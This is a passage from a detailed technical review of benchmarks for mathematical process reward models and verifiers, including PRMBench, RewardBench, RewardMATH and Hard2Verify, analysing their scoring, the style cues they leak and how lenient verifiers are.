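| Statement that contradicts established facts | 84.8 | 72.9 | 73.7 |
| Contradiction between steps | 85.0 | 71.3 | 71.1 |
| Rule that holds elsewhere but not here | 81.3 | 71.0 | 72.2 |
| False statement made with great confidence | 86.1 | 71.8 | 78.6 |
| Missing condition | 81.6 | 60.3 | 60.3 |
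| Subtly altered statement | 82.1 | 65.7 | 71.2 |
| None (alternative correct solution) | 96.2 | 99.8 | 99.4 |
| Overall | 83.8 | 68.8 | 68.2 |

The overall score of 68.8 was the highest of any model, though o1-mini matched it on a sample of only 394 cases. The human score comes from three volunteers with a bachelor's degree or equivalent, who judged 450 cases between them. It is a rough guide to what educated people can do, and experts might do better. Missing conditions produced one of the widest gaps between people and Gemini, about 21 points. A verifier can't spot a missing condition by rereading what is written, so this weakness plausibly extends to sampled errors.

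These scores look like those of ProcessBench but measure something else. A PRMBench verifier judges every step, and its score is

PRMScore = ½ × (F1 on right steps + F1 on wrong steps)

where F1 is the usual combination of precision and recall. About 16% of the steps are wrong. A verifier that approved every step would have an F1 of about 92 on right steps and zero on wrong ones, for a PRMScore of 46. On ProcessBench the same verifier would score zero.

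A quarter of the cases involve redundant or circular steps, which Song and colleagues count as faults because they waste effort. A redundant step can be true, and PRM800K's labellers could have marked it neutral. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B flagged only 5.4% of the redundant steps, which lowers its PRMScore, but a teacher marking for correctness would also leave true, redundant steps unflagged.

The five volunteers who checked a tenth of PRMBench's cases judged over 92% of the changes to be reasonable. If that tenth is typical, up to about 500 unreasonable cases remain in the benchmark. In one example that Song and colleagues print, the labels mark steps as wrong before any false equation appears. The problem is to multiply four factors of the form 1 + cos θ, and the original solution reduces the product to sin²(π/8) × sin²(3π/8), which is 1/8. GPT-4o inserted a detour through the formula for the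 sum of two sines, and the labels mark steps 8 to 15 as wrong. But step 9 states the formula correctly, and steps 10 and 11 apply it correctly. The first false equation is in step 12, which equates 2 sin(π/4) cos(π/8), about 1.31, with √2, about 1.41. A careful verifier that first flagged an error at step 12 would lose marks on steps 8 to 11.

The same solution then drops the detour and gives the right answer without justifying it, adding that "the mistake didn't change the value" of the result. A model solving the problem would be unlikely to write this. This is only one case, but it shows that an instruction to insert an error can leave traces in the text, and a verifier could learn to recognise those traces instead of checking the mathematics.

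The 165 alternative solutions are a weak test of whether verifiers accept unfamiliar methods. Every step in them is correct, so a verifier that accepts everything scores 100, as did several models that missed most of the inserted errors. Another language model wrote the solutions, so their methods may be fairly familiar to the verifiers.

### Socratic-PRMBench: errors sorted by reasoning pattern

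*Socratic-PRMBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) sorts inserted errors by the pattern of reasoning in which they occur. It distinguishes six patterns: restating the problem, breaking it into parts, gathering relevant facts, deducing, checking earlier steps, and combining results into a conclusion. A Qwen model that the team had trained to label its steps by pattern wrote the solutions. GPT-4o checked them and inserted 20 types of error, and Gemini 2.5 Pro removed cases where the error was implausible or of the wrong type, leaving 2,995 cases. Three volunteers reviewed a tenth of the data and agreed with Gemini's decisions 93.3% of the time.

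The filter kept a solution only if Gemini confirmed that it was wrong, so it was likely to remove errors too subtle for Gemini to detect, even though Gemini was given the error type to look for. By contrast, the selection in PRM800K favoured errors that a PRM had missed.

OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest PRMScore, 75.7, and the best PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, scored 68.0. That PRM averaged nearly 80 on errors in combining results but only about 57 on errors in breaking up the problem. Li and colleagues suggest that the training data for PRMs contains plenty of deduction but too few examples of rarer reasoning patterns.

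The position of the errors could also explain much of this difference. Solutions restate the problem at the start and combine results at the end. On average, the first wrong step is step 1.5 for errors in restating, 3.0 for errors in breaking up the problem, 5.4 for deduction and 7.2 for combining. In PRMBench, several PRMs got better at detecting errors the later they occurred. More steps also follow an early error, and their correctness is debatable. Cases with an error in restating have 4.2 steps labelled wrong on average, compared with 2.0 for combining, so a score that covers every step includes more doubtful labels when the error comes early. Inserting the same type of error at different points in a solution would separate the two explanations.

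### Inserted and sampled errors compared

Several verifiers have scores on more than one of these benchmarks. ProcessBench contains sampled errors and the other two contain errors inserted by GPT-4o.

| Verifier | ProcessBench | PRMBench | Socratic-PRMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 87.9 | 68.8 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 65.5 | 68.0 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 71.5 | 63.6 | – |
| GPT-4o | 61.9 | 66.8 | 70.8 |
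| Skywork-PRM-7B | 42.1 | 65.1 | 43.6 |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 31.5 | 47.0 | 64.4 |

GPT-4o scores 26 points below o1-mini on the sampled errors in ProcessBench but only two points below it on PRMBench, where it also moves ahead of QwQ-32B-Preview. GPT-4o may have an advantage on PRMBench because it inserted the errors itself, but the scoring formula could produce much of the same effect by compressing most verifiers' scores into a range of about 46 to 70. Doubtful labels like those in the sine example would also lower a strong verifier's score more than a weak one's.

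The last two rows are a reason to read the table cautiously. The two benchmarks of inserted errors use the same model to insert them and the same scoring formula, yet they rank Skywork-PRM-7B and Math-Shepherd-7B in opposite orders, and both gaps are about 20 points. Skywork's PRM gives each step a number, and the tester has to choose the threshold below which a step counts as wrong. On Socratic-PRMBench it flagged 93.0% of the wrong steps but approved only 22.7% of the right ones, so the threshold was probably much too strict. Song and colleagues report a score of 65.1 for this PRM in their main results and 36.2 in a later comparison. Differences of this size could easily hide any effect of inserting errors instead of sampling them.

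Usefulness in practice doesn't show which method is better either. Song and colleagues had PRMs choose the best of eight solutions, then ranked the PRMs by how many right answers they chose and by PRMScore. The rank correlation was between −0.05 and 0.28, depending on which PRMs and problems they included. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the PRM trained on human labels was the best at locating errors on ProcessBench but chose slightly fewer right answers than the one trained on Qwen continuations, 64.9% against 65.9%. The PRMs all perform so similarly at choosing answers that these results are weak evidence about either benchmark.

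The main reason to insert errors is to test rare types, which may appear only a few times in a sampled test. With 757 inserted examples, a measured recall near 50% is accurate to within about four percentage points. But average recall over equally common types reflects a mix of errors that no author produces. If a verifier catches 90% of miscalculations and 40% of missing conditions, its average over the two types is 65%, but its recall is 80% on a generator whose errors are four-fifths miscalculations and one-fifth missing conditions. Real mixes can be very uneven. In LSR-Ben, miscalculations made up 46.5% of the sampled errors in chemistry and 3.0% of those in computer science.

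In principle, one could combine the frequency of each error type among sampled errors with the recall for that type among inserted ones. This works only if inserted errors are as hard to detect as sampled errors of the same type. Results from hardware design and peer review suggest that inserted errors may be easier to detect, but nobody can check this for mathematics with the present benchmarks because ProcessBench doesn't record error types. Zheng and colleagues thought it impractical to ask annotators for error types. Sun and colleagues did ask, and their annotators had bachelor's degrees rather than doctoral-level training, so it seems feasible for at least some subjects.

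Until someone makes that comparison, sampled errors are safer for estimating how many of a known generator's mistakes a verifier will miss. Inserted errors are better for finding which kinds of error it overlooks, provided that people check the labels. Errors could also be inserted into correct solutions written by people, an advantage that neither PRMBench nor Socratic-PRMBench uses, since both start from correct solutions written by language models. People would then have chosen the notation, level of detail and method, and only the errors would come from a model.

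## RewardBench and RewardMATH: human-written right answers paired with model-written wrong ones

Language models wrote both the right and the wrong solutions in ProcessBench and PRMBench. RewardBench, a widely used benchmark from 2024, included solutions written by people, but only correct ones, so a system could score very high or very low on the benchmark's mathematics questions without checking any mathematics.

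### How a preference pair tests a reward model

A *reward model* gives a whole answer a single number, which should be higher for better answers. (A PRM does the same for each step.) Developers use the number to pick the best of several answers, or train another model to produce answers that score highly. To build a reward model, they collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, record which answer in each pair is better, and adjust the scores *r* until the formula

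P(A is better than B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

fits the recorded choices as well as possible. Only the difference between the scores matters. If A scores 3 and B scores 1, the formula gives A an 88% chance of being better, and it gives the same result for scores of 13 and 11.

Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, used such pairs to build RewardBench. Each item has a prompt, a better "chosen" answer and a worse "rejected" one. The reward model scores the two answers separately and gets the item right if the chosen one scores higher, so random scoring would give 50% accuracy. Testers don't need to set a threshold for what counts as wrong; setting one caused trouble with Skywork's PRM. But a correct result shows only that the reward model can tell the two texts apart, perhaps by a difference unrelated to correctness.

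### Authorship as a cue to correctness

RewardBench has 2,985 prompts on chat, safety and reasoning, including 447 mathematics problems from MATH. For each problem, the chosen answer is the human-written reference solution, and the rejected answer is a faulty solution from the second phase of PRM800K, written by the version of GPT-4 that Lightman and colleagues had trained. Both solutions already existed, so making the pairs took little work.

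In all 447 pairs, a person wrote the right solution and GPT-4 wrote the wrong one. The human solutions are typically shorter and skip steps, while GPT-4's spell out each step. A reward model that always favoured the shorter text would therefore score close to 100%.

Because reward models tend to favour long answers, Lambert and colleagues designed RewardBench so that the chosen answers are about as long as the rejected ones or shorter. This stops models from scoring well by preferring long answers, but it rewards a preference for short ones. Lambert and colleagues also acknowledge that formatting in the reasoning questions may give misleading cues.

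By comparison, most of the code pairs in RewardBench differ by only one or two tokens (words or pieces of words), so there is little difference in style for a reward model to use.

| Reward model | Mathematics | Code, average of six languages |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98.7% | 96% |
| oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b | 95.1% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 72.5% | 97% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 61.1% | 96% |
| beaver-7b-v1.0-reward | 8.7% | 60% |

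The Pythia model, with only 1.4 billion parameters, beat GPT-4o by 23 points in mathematics and lost to it by 37 in code. It probably wasn't better at mathematics than GPT-4o. The Beaver model was as good at code as the Pythia model, yet it ranked the wrong solution higher in 91.3% of the 447 mathematics pairs. Not knowing any mathematics can't explain this, because a model that guessed would almost always score between 45% and 55%. Both models evidently distinguished the two kinds of text quite reliably, but the Pythia model tended to prefer the human-written right answers and the Beaver model the model-written wrong ones.

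Another experiment by Lambert and colleagues suggests that length affected the scores. Some chat models can serve as reward models if a tester measures how much more probable an answer is under the finished model than under an earlier version. When the researchers used only the finished model's probability, the overall scores of fourteen such models fell by between 4.5 and 18 points. Most of their reasoning scores rose, one by 13.7 points, and the rest barely fell. A raw probability shrinks with every token, which favours short answers, and in the mathematics pairs the short answer is usually the right one. However, code makes up half of the reasoning score, and a bug may also make a program less probable, so length may not be the whole explanation.

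ArmoRM's 98.7% is ambiguous for the same reason. It may be good at checking mathematics, but these pairs can't show it.

### RewardMATH: one rewritten solution against nine wrong ones

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024) pointed out this mismatch in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* and built a replacement called RewardMATH, which has 483 problems, also from MATH. GPT-4 rewrote the correct solutions in the more detailed style of model-written text, and each is compared with nine incorrect solutions from several models. A reward model gets a problem right only if it scores the correct solution above all nine, so random scoring would succeed 10% of the time.

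*AceMath* (2024) tested its own reward models on both benchmarks and reports that accuracy on the RewardBench problems had reached a ceiling above 95%, while most reward models scored about 30% or less on RewardMATH. It attributes the high RewardBench scores partly to the difference in style between the human-written right answers and the model-written wrong ones.

RewardMATH changed the number of candidates as well as the style, and ranking the right solution first is harder when there are more wrong ones. Suppose a reward model wins 95% of its individual comparisons. Against nine wrong solutions, it loses an average of 9 × 0.05 = 0.45 comparisons per problem. However those losses are distributed, it can lose one or more comparisons on at most 45% of the problems, so its accuracy is at least 55%. An accuracy of 30% therefore means that the individual comparisons also became harder.

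To estimate how much harder nine wrong solutions make the test than one, one can assume that the scores of right and wrong solutions are independent and follow bell curves of equal width. A model that scores the right solution above a single wrong one 95% of the time would then score it above all nine about 77% of the time. An accuracy of 30% against all nine would correspond to about 73% against one.

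| | One wrong solution | Nine wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50% | 10% |
| Comparisons as easy as RewardBench's | 95% | 77% |
| Comparisons hard enough to give 30% | 73% | 30% |

On these assumptions, the extra candidates account for 18 of the 65 points lost and harder comparisons for the other 47. These estimates are rough because 95% and 30% are round figures for groups of models. Style may also not be the only reason the comparisons are harder, since the wrong solutions no longer come from GPT-4 alone.

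The change in rankings is better evidence that style mattered. Extra candidates should lower every model's accuracy without moving the worst models above the best. But the Pythia model, which was near the top on RewardBench, did worse on RewardMATH than beaver-7b-v2.0-reward, which was at the bottom on RewardBench. We would expect this reversal if the style cue in RewardBench had helped the Pythia model and hurt the beaver model.

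Most general language models used as judges, apart from the GPT-4 family, scored close to zero on RewardMATH, well below chance. Kim and colleagues found that these models tended to give all ten solutions the same mark, and the benchmark counts a tie as a failure. Their scores therefore can't be compared directly with those of reward models that output finely graded numbers.

### Which benchmark predicts usefulness?

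If style inflated the RewardBench scores, they should be a poor guide to how well a reward model works in practice. There it usually compares solutions from a single generator, which are similar in style, so a preference for terse human prose doesn't help. Kim and colleagues found that RewardMATH scores correlated strongly with the results of using a reward model to improve another model's answers, while scores on the mathematics part of RewardBench showed almost no correlation. With some reward models, including the Pythia model, the real accuracy of the answers soon began to fall as the researchers optimised harder for the reward model's scores.

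They also mixed the right and wrong solutions of the two benchmarks to see which design best predicted these results. They concluded that it helps both to make right and wrong solutions more alike and to compare each right solution with many wrong ones. The second change is useful even without bias in style, because a reward model that picks the best of many answers has to avoid every bad one.

Scores on RewardMATH also seem to depend more on mathematical ability than scores on RewardBench do. *Confidence as a Reward* (2025) tested eight Llama and Qwen models and found a correlation of 0.83 between their scores on MATH problems and their scores as judges on RewardMATH, though this is a small sample. On RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the Qwen1.5 chat models' scores fell with size, from 93.7% at 7 billion parameters to 91.7% at 14 billion and 82.8% at 72 billion.

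RewardMATH may still contain a weaker cue to authorship. GPT-4 rewrote every right solution, while the wrong ones come from a mixture of models, so a reward model that favours GPT-4's style could score higher. The rewriting also left no human-written solutions, so a high score on RewardMATH doesn't show that a reward model can judge solutions in the terse style of a textbook or a competition answer.

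### RewardBench 2 and questions with many right answers

About 70% of the 1,865 prompts in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) are questions that people had asked chatbots and that had not appeared in earlier benchmarks. Scores are about 20 points lower than on the first RewardBench, partly because of the format. In five of the six subsets, a reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so random guessing scores 25%, which is 25 points lower than on the first RewardBench.

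The mathematics subset has 183 questions, ranging from school geometry to university calculus, with some physics and chemistry. Language models wrote both the right and the wrong answers while trying to solve the problems. Malik and colleagues used majority voting to find questions with one right and three wrong answers, then checked every item by hand. A reward model therefore can't pick out the right answer by telling human writing from model writing. But because people wrote only the questions, the subset, like RewardMATH, contains no human errors.

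The ranking also looks more sensible, since no small specialised model beats a far more capable general one by 23 points, as the Pythia model had done. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong general model at the time, scored 89.8% in mathematics, and the best overall reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 77.6%. With only 183 questions, though, a difference of a few points means little.

Another subset, called Ties, has 102 questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The score depends partly on whether every right answer outscores every wrong one, and partly on whether the gap between the lowest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one is larger than the spread among the right ones. If the right colours score between 4 and 5 and the best wrong answer scores 2.5, the gap is 1.5 and the spread is 1, so the reward model passes both tests.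 If "red" scored 9 instead, the spread would be 5 and the model would fail the second test, though it would still rank every right answer above every wrong one.

The scoring rule would suit mathematics well, though the colour example is trivial. A tester could give a reward model a terse human proof and a detailed model-written proof of the same theorem, both correct, along with some wrong ones. A large gap between the scores of the two correct proofs would expose a bias towards one style that ordinary accuracy can hide. Ties doesn't include such proofs. Scores on it vary a good deal even among strong models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 67.2 and Claude Opus 4 scored 83.7.

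Some evidence supports the original RewardBench as a whole. Malik and colleagues trained their own reward models, and for 17 of them, overall scores on RewardBench and RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.97. The scores of other developers' models agreed less well, which Malik and colleagues suggest may be because those developers had tuned their models to the first benchmark. Mathematics also makes up only about a ninth of the original overall score, so this correlation can't show that the mathematics pairs are sound.

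### What a balanced test would contain

RewardBench includes human-written solutions, which most other benchmarks leave out, but uses them only as right answers. Authorship therefore predicts correctness perfectly, and the benchmark cannot measure recall on human errors because models wrote all the wrong solutions.

A balanced test would include four solutions to each problem: a right and a wrong one written by people, and a right and a wrong one written by models. Pairing each right solution with each wrong one gives four kinds of pair. The table shows how a reward model that always favours human style would score on each kind, and how one that judges only the mathematics, without error, would score.

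| Right solution by | Wrong solution by | Always favours human style | Judges only the mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | A model | 100% | 100% |
| A model | A person | 0% | 100% |
| A person | A person | 50% | 100% |
| A model | A model | 50% | 100% |

RewardBench has only the first kind of pair, where the two reward models are indistinguishable. RewardMATH and the mathematics part of RewardBench 2 have only the last kind. The style-driven model would average 50% across all four kinds, but it would be better to publish the four scores separately, because an average could hide a weakness on human errors.

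Even this design could go wrong if the human solutions came from different sources. Polished textbook answers and hurried wrong attempts from an exam would differ in length and neatness, and a reward model could tell them apart by those differences instead of by authorship. It would be safer to take right and wrong solutions from the same exam, and to have every generator contribute to both classes. The wrong human solutions would take the most work, because someone has to collect and check them, whereas RewardBench could reuse an existing answer key.

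Having one model rewrite everything in a uniform style would be cheaper, but the rewriting might correct an error or add one. It also would not show how the reward model handles the original human text. Style can have a large effect. In *RM-Bench* (Liu et al., 2025), even leading reward models averaged only 46.6% accuracy on pairs where style favored the wrong answer, below the 50% expected by chance. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga et al., 2025) found that minor changes to the input sometimes reduced accuracy to well below chance. The Open Proof Corpus and ProofVerifier projects have looked for similar effects in models that judge whole proofs.

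PRMs may be less sensitive to wording. *Reward Under Attack* found that rewording a correct solution barely changed the scores that leading PRMs gave it. The same PRMs often missed deliberately corrupted reasoning, so a PRM can be insensitive to style and still be poor at finding errors. Only the pairs in which both solutions have the same kind of author would measure error detection separately from style.

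## Hard2Verify: errors made by stronger models

The errors in ProcessBench come from open models available in 2024, and stronger models may make errors that are harder to find. *Hard2Verify*, which a Salesforce team released in 2025, tests verifiers on solutions by three of the strongest models of that year. The PRM Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 on ProcessBench and 37.3 on the same task in Hard2Verify. The benchmarks differ in many ways, so the stronger models' errors may explain only part of the drop.

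### Eighty problems and 200 solutions

The 80 problems come from ten olympiad-level competitions and became public in 2024 or later. Thirty-nine are from shortlists for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and 12 are from the Putnam, a North American university competition. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote one solution to each problem, without web search or code, and divided it into steps. The team dropped solutions with garbled output or only a few long, dense steps, which left 200 solutions with 1,860 steps. Of these solutions, 78.5% answer open-ended questions, such as proofs, compared with 10.3% in ProcessBench.

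Labelling the steps took 52 annotators more than 500 hours. Each solution took an average of 90 minutes to grade and another 63 to review, and went through three rounds of review. The annotators had the official solutions, with a warning that other approaches could be valid. They could also consult language models, which may have biased some labels towards a model's judgement.

Under the strict marking rules, a step is wrong if it depends on an earlier wrong step, applies a theorem whose conditions aren't met, or uses "follows similarly" for a case to which the earlier argument doesn't carry over. If a proof leaves out a case entirely, annotators mark its last step as wrong. They marked 780 steps (42%) as wrong, and the published percentages imply that only 42 of the 200 solutions are right throughout. Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three generators, got four of its 72 solutions right,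 so it wrote 68 of the 158 wrong solutions (43%).

### How much the verifiers accept

*Hard2Verify* tests 29 verifiers on two main tasks. The first is to judge every step, and the second is to find the first wrong step, as on ProcessBench. The last column shows F1 on the second task.

| Verifier | Right steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected | Right solutions passed | First errors located | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
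| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% | 78.6% | 62.7% | 69.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 94.5% | 61.7% | 78.6% | 49.4% | 60.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1% | 78.6% | 52.4% | 52.5% | 52.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% | 81.0% | 25.9% | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 89.5% | 22.1% | 55.6% | 28.0% | 37.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 14.1% | 92.9% | 12.0% | 21.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.4% | 10.1% | 97.6% | 1.3% | 2.5 |

The weak verifiers accept almost everything. Llama-3.3-70B scored 58.0 on ProcessBench, but on Hard2Verify it accepted nine out of ten wrong steps and located the first error in only two of the 158 wrong solutions.

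In a solution to a 2023 IMO shortlist problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the coefficients of two polynomials after showing only that the polynomials were equal at a single point. That isn't enough, since *x* + 1 and 2*x* are equal at *x* = 1 but have different coefficients. The annotators marked the step as wrong, but the verifier Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, accepted it without mentioning the gap. When the team read Seed-OSS-36B's verdicts on IMO-level problems, it repeatedly found that the verifier had accepted claims the solution had only partly justified.

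Some of this leniency can be removed without further training. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, recorded a verifier's internal state just before it wrongly accepted a step and just before it correctly rejected one. Adding the average difference to the verifier's state during later checks made it stricter, so it caught more errors but also rejected more correct solutions. A verifier may therefore score low on wrong steps because it is lenient, and not only because it can't follow the mathematics.

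The wording of the task also affects the results. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct rejected 4 of the 42 correct solutions when asked to judge every step, but 24 when asked to find the first wrong step. Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 for locating first errors rose from 52.5 to 62.8 when the team inferred the first error from its verdicts on all the steps, while Seed-OSS-36B's fell from 45.2 to 33.6.

Which errors a verifier misses also depends heavily on chance. In Wang, Singh and colleagues' *Reasoning Jury* (2026), gpt-oss-120b checked the solutions three times and caught between 52% and 55% of the wrong steps each time. Counting a step as wrong if any of the three checks flagged it raised this to 74%, with a modest increase in false alarms. A majority vote caught only 52%, because the checks often caught different errors.

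Wang and colleagues also tested how well newer models judge every step. With the original prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 85.3, about the same as GPT-5's 85.8. With a more demanding prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7 because it missed 37.5% of the wrong steps. The best models may therefore have little room to improve on this task, although locating the first error is harder.

### Why the PRM's score fell

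The PRM's score of 37.3 is based on fairly few solutions. Its percentages are consistent with a test on 100 solutions, half the benchmark, in which it accepted 10 of 18 correct solutions and located the error in 23 of 82 wrong ones. The team chose the PRM's threshold as a compromise between three tasks, using 100 of the benchmark's solutions, so another threshold might do somewhat better on this task. Neither the small sample nor the choice of threshold could plausibly explain a fall of 41 points.

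ProcessBench's easier problems explain part of the fall. The PRM averaged 78.3 across ProcessBench, so even if it scored 100 on the grade-school and ordinary competition sets, it must have averaged at least 56.6 on the two olympiad-level sets. Leaving out the easier sets can therefore account for at most 21.7 points of the fall, and the PRM scored at least 19.3 points higher on the older olympiad problems than on the new ones.

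Several other changes could have produced those 19 points or more:

- **Length.** Wang and colleagues measured an average of about 2,000 tokens per solution, 2.7 times as many as in ProcessBench's olympiad sets. A verifier that wrongly flags 5% of right steps, independently of one another, passes 77% of right solutions with five steps but only 60% of those with ten.
- **Familiar problems.** ProcessBench's problems had been public for years, so the PRM may have met some of them in training.
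- **Proofs.** The *Hard2Verify* team notes that PRMs tend to measure whether a step could lead to the right final answer. In a proof there may be no such answer, and a step can point in the right direction without being justified.
- **Labelling.** The rule about carried-forward errors can't affect the first error, but the rules about justification can. So can the convention of marking the last step when a case is missing, because a verifier that flags the place where the solution should have introduced the case gets no credit.

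The PRM's results suggest that much of its difficulty is in locating errors. It flagged at least one step in 64 of the 82 wrong solutions, but in 41 of those the first step it flagged was not the one the annotators had marked. In some of these 41, it may have flagged a correct step and so rejected a wrong solution by luck. It also rejected 8 of the 18 right solutions, so it doesn't fit the pattern of a verifier that accepts everything.

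The strength of the generators probably contributed as well, given the low recall on strong generators' errors in *Variation in Verification*. Zhou and colleagues also sorted the problems in that study into four groups by how often the models solved them. Verifiers accepted more of the right solutions as the problems became easier, but the share of wrong solutions they rejected showed no clear trend. Missed first errors hold down the PRM's score here (passing every right solution would raise it only to 43.8), so stronger generators are a better explanation than harder problems. However, Zhou and colleagues used general models as verifiers, judged solutions by their final answers, and had no problems as hard as most of those on an IMO shortlist.

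None of this requires new kinds of error. If stronger generators make fewer obvious errors, the mix changes even if the remaining types are all old. Hard2Verify doesn't count its errors by type, and its printed examples are an unproved generalisation and a missing case, both familiar from students' proofs. New kinds of error could account for anything from none of the remaining gap to a large part of it. Scoring the PRM separately on the 43 solutions to questions that aren't open-ended would start to narrow that range by showing how much the proofs matter.

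### Models that check their own solutions

The three models that wrote the solutions also served as verifiers, so *Hard2Verify* could compare how each judged its own solutions and the others'. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each accepted correct steps most often in their own solutions. The difference was clear for Gemini, which accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions and 85.1% of those in GPT-5's.

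The pattern was less simple for wrong steps. Gemini and GPT-5 both caught the smallest share of errors in Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's low score on its own work may reflect errors that are hard to catch rather than a particular weakness at spotting its own mistakes. All three verifiers, including Claude Sonnet 4 itself, found Claude's errors the easiest to catch. Claude was poor at catching errors by the two stronger models.

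This comparison holds the competitions, annotators and marking rules constant, so it is better evidence about generators than the comparison with ProcessBench. It is still flawed because one early mistake can make every later step wrong under the strict rules, and a verifier that finds the mistake can then reject all of those steps. Claude wrote the most steps and had the largest share of wrong ones, so its errors may look easier to catch partly because more of them follow from an earlier error.

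Lu and colleagues' larger study found clearer signs of bias. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. Lu and colleagues suggest that strong reasoning models already check their work while solving, which leaves little for a second check to find. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 models' solutions and 73% of the DeepSeek models', but in only 1–2% of those by the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. If this explanation is right, the errors that remain in a strong model's solution are the ones its own checking tends to miss.

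*Hard2Verify* also tests whether checking is easier than solving. For each of a model's own solutions, it compares the share of steps that were right with the share that the model judged correctly. The second share was usually higher, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. A model that approved every step would judge only the right steps correctly, so the two shares would be equal without any checking, and only the amount by which the second exceeds the first is evidence of skill.

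### VerifierBench: university-level proofs in 2026

A newer benchmark, VerifierBench, shows a similar weakness in stronger verifiers. It is part of *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) and contains 888 model-written proofs for problems from university courses, textbooks, doctoral qualifying exams and a student contest. In each proof, experts marked the first fatal error, which breaks the whole argument, and any smaller, "recoverable" errors before it.

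A verifier gives a verdict and its reasons, and another model, gpt-oss-120b, compares them with the experts' notes. A verifier that rejects an invalid proof gets 1 point if its reasons match the notes fully, 0.75 if they match on the main error and 0.5 if they match poorly. It gets 0 if it accepts the proof. The last two columns of the table take these marks for reasons into account.

| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Score on invalid proofs | F1 |
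|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8 | 65.1 |
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1 | 64.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1 | 55.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0 | 51.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% | 32.0 | 47.9 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has the best F1, 65.1, and GPT-5.5 leads with 76.0 if only the verdict counts. These models were current in July 2026, and later ones may do better. All of them are weakest at rejecting invalid proofs. Claude Opus 4.8 could write acceptable proofs for 59% of the undergraduate problems in the same suite, but it accepted more than 60% of the invalid proofs.

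Kong and colleagues also classified the errors that GPT-5.5 missed. Of the 112 invalid proofs it accepted, 51 contained an unjustified logical leap, 15 a miscalculation, and 14 an incomplete argument. These are counts, not miss rates, so leaps may be the most frequent miss because they are the most common error in the benchmark. GPT-5.5 also rejected 95 valid proofs, nearly all because it was too strict about conventional omissions or harmless choices of notation.

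VerifierBench treats a proof as correct only if it has no errors of either type, so a sound proof with one slip in notation counts as invalid, and a verifier that reasonably accepts it loses marks. Kong and colleagues don't report how many of the invalid proofs have only recoverable errors, so some of the verifiers' apparent leniency could be a disagreement about standards.

Kong and colleagues also relied on a single verifier, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, to choose the proofs. They had it judge each proof several times and kept the plausible ones on which its verdicts varied. As in PRM800K, this favours errors that are hard for similar verifiers to detect, but it probably excluded errors so subtle that this model missed them every time.

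The verifier gpt-oss-120b was tested on both benchmarks, and it rejected 79.8% of the wrong solutions in Hard2Verify and 38.7% of the invalid proofs in VerifierBench. The benchmarks also differ in subject, prompt, selection and treatment of small slips, and Kong and colleagues describe the generators only as various top-tier models, so nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from which models wrote the proofs.

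### When test data should match model output

*Hard2Verify* uses model-written solutions. It argues that verifiers will mostly check the output of strong models, so a test should contain errors that such models make naturally. It rules out inserting errors into correct solutions, and adds that human-written text can differ greatly from model-written text in style and substance.

This is a sound argument for a developer who wants to train a model on its own proofs or pick the best of several attempts. It also supports updating the test, because by late 2026 a developer would be using newer generators than the three in Hard2Verify. In their work on strictness, Zhou and colleagues cite evidence that verifiers trained on earlier models' answers do poorly on newer models' answers.

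The argument fails when people write the proofs. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, name reviewing human-written proofs as one use for verifiers, and they test their method on research papers as well as on Hard2Verify. Teachers and competition organisers might also want a verifier for students' work. A test suited to that use would need human errors, which neither benchmark here includes. A mathematician who rewrites half of a model's draft would need a test with both human and model errors.

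The difference in style and substance between human and model-written text is a reason to leave human text out only if nobody will use the verifier on it. The team doesn't measure this difference, but if it is as large as they believe, a high score on model-written proofs is poor evidence that a verifier can check proofs written by people.

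## The Open Proof Corpus and ProofVerifier: judging proofs from unfamiliar sources

Developers often train a verifier on proofs from some models and then use it on proofs from other sources. The Open Proof Corpus (OPC) is a large collection of model-written competition proofs, and ProofVerifier is a later family of verifiers trained on more varied data. A verifier trained on the OPC did well on held-out proofs from the corpus, but on ProofVerifier's test it did worse than the base model it was trained from. This may be because different models wrote the test's proofs, but there are other possible reasons.

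### Five thousand proofs graded by people

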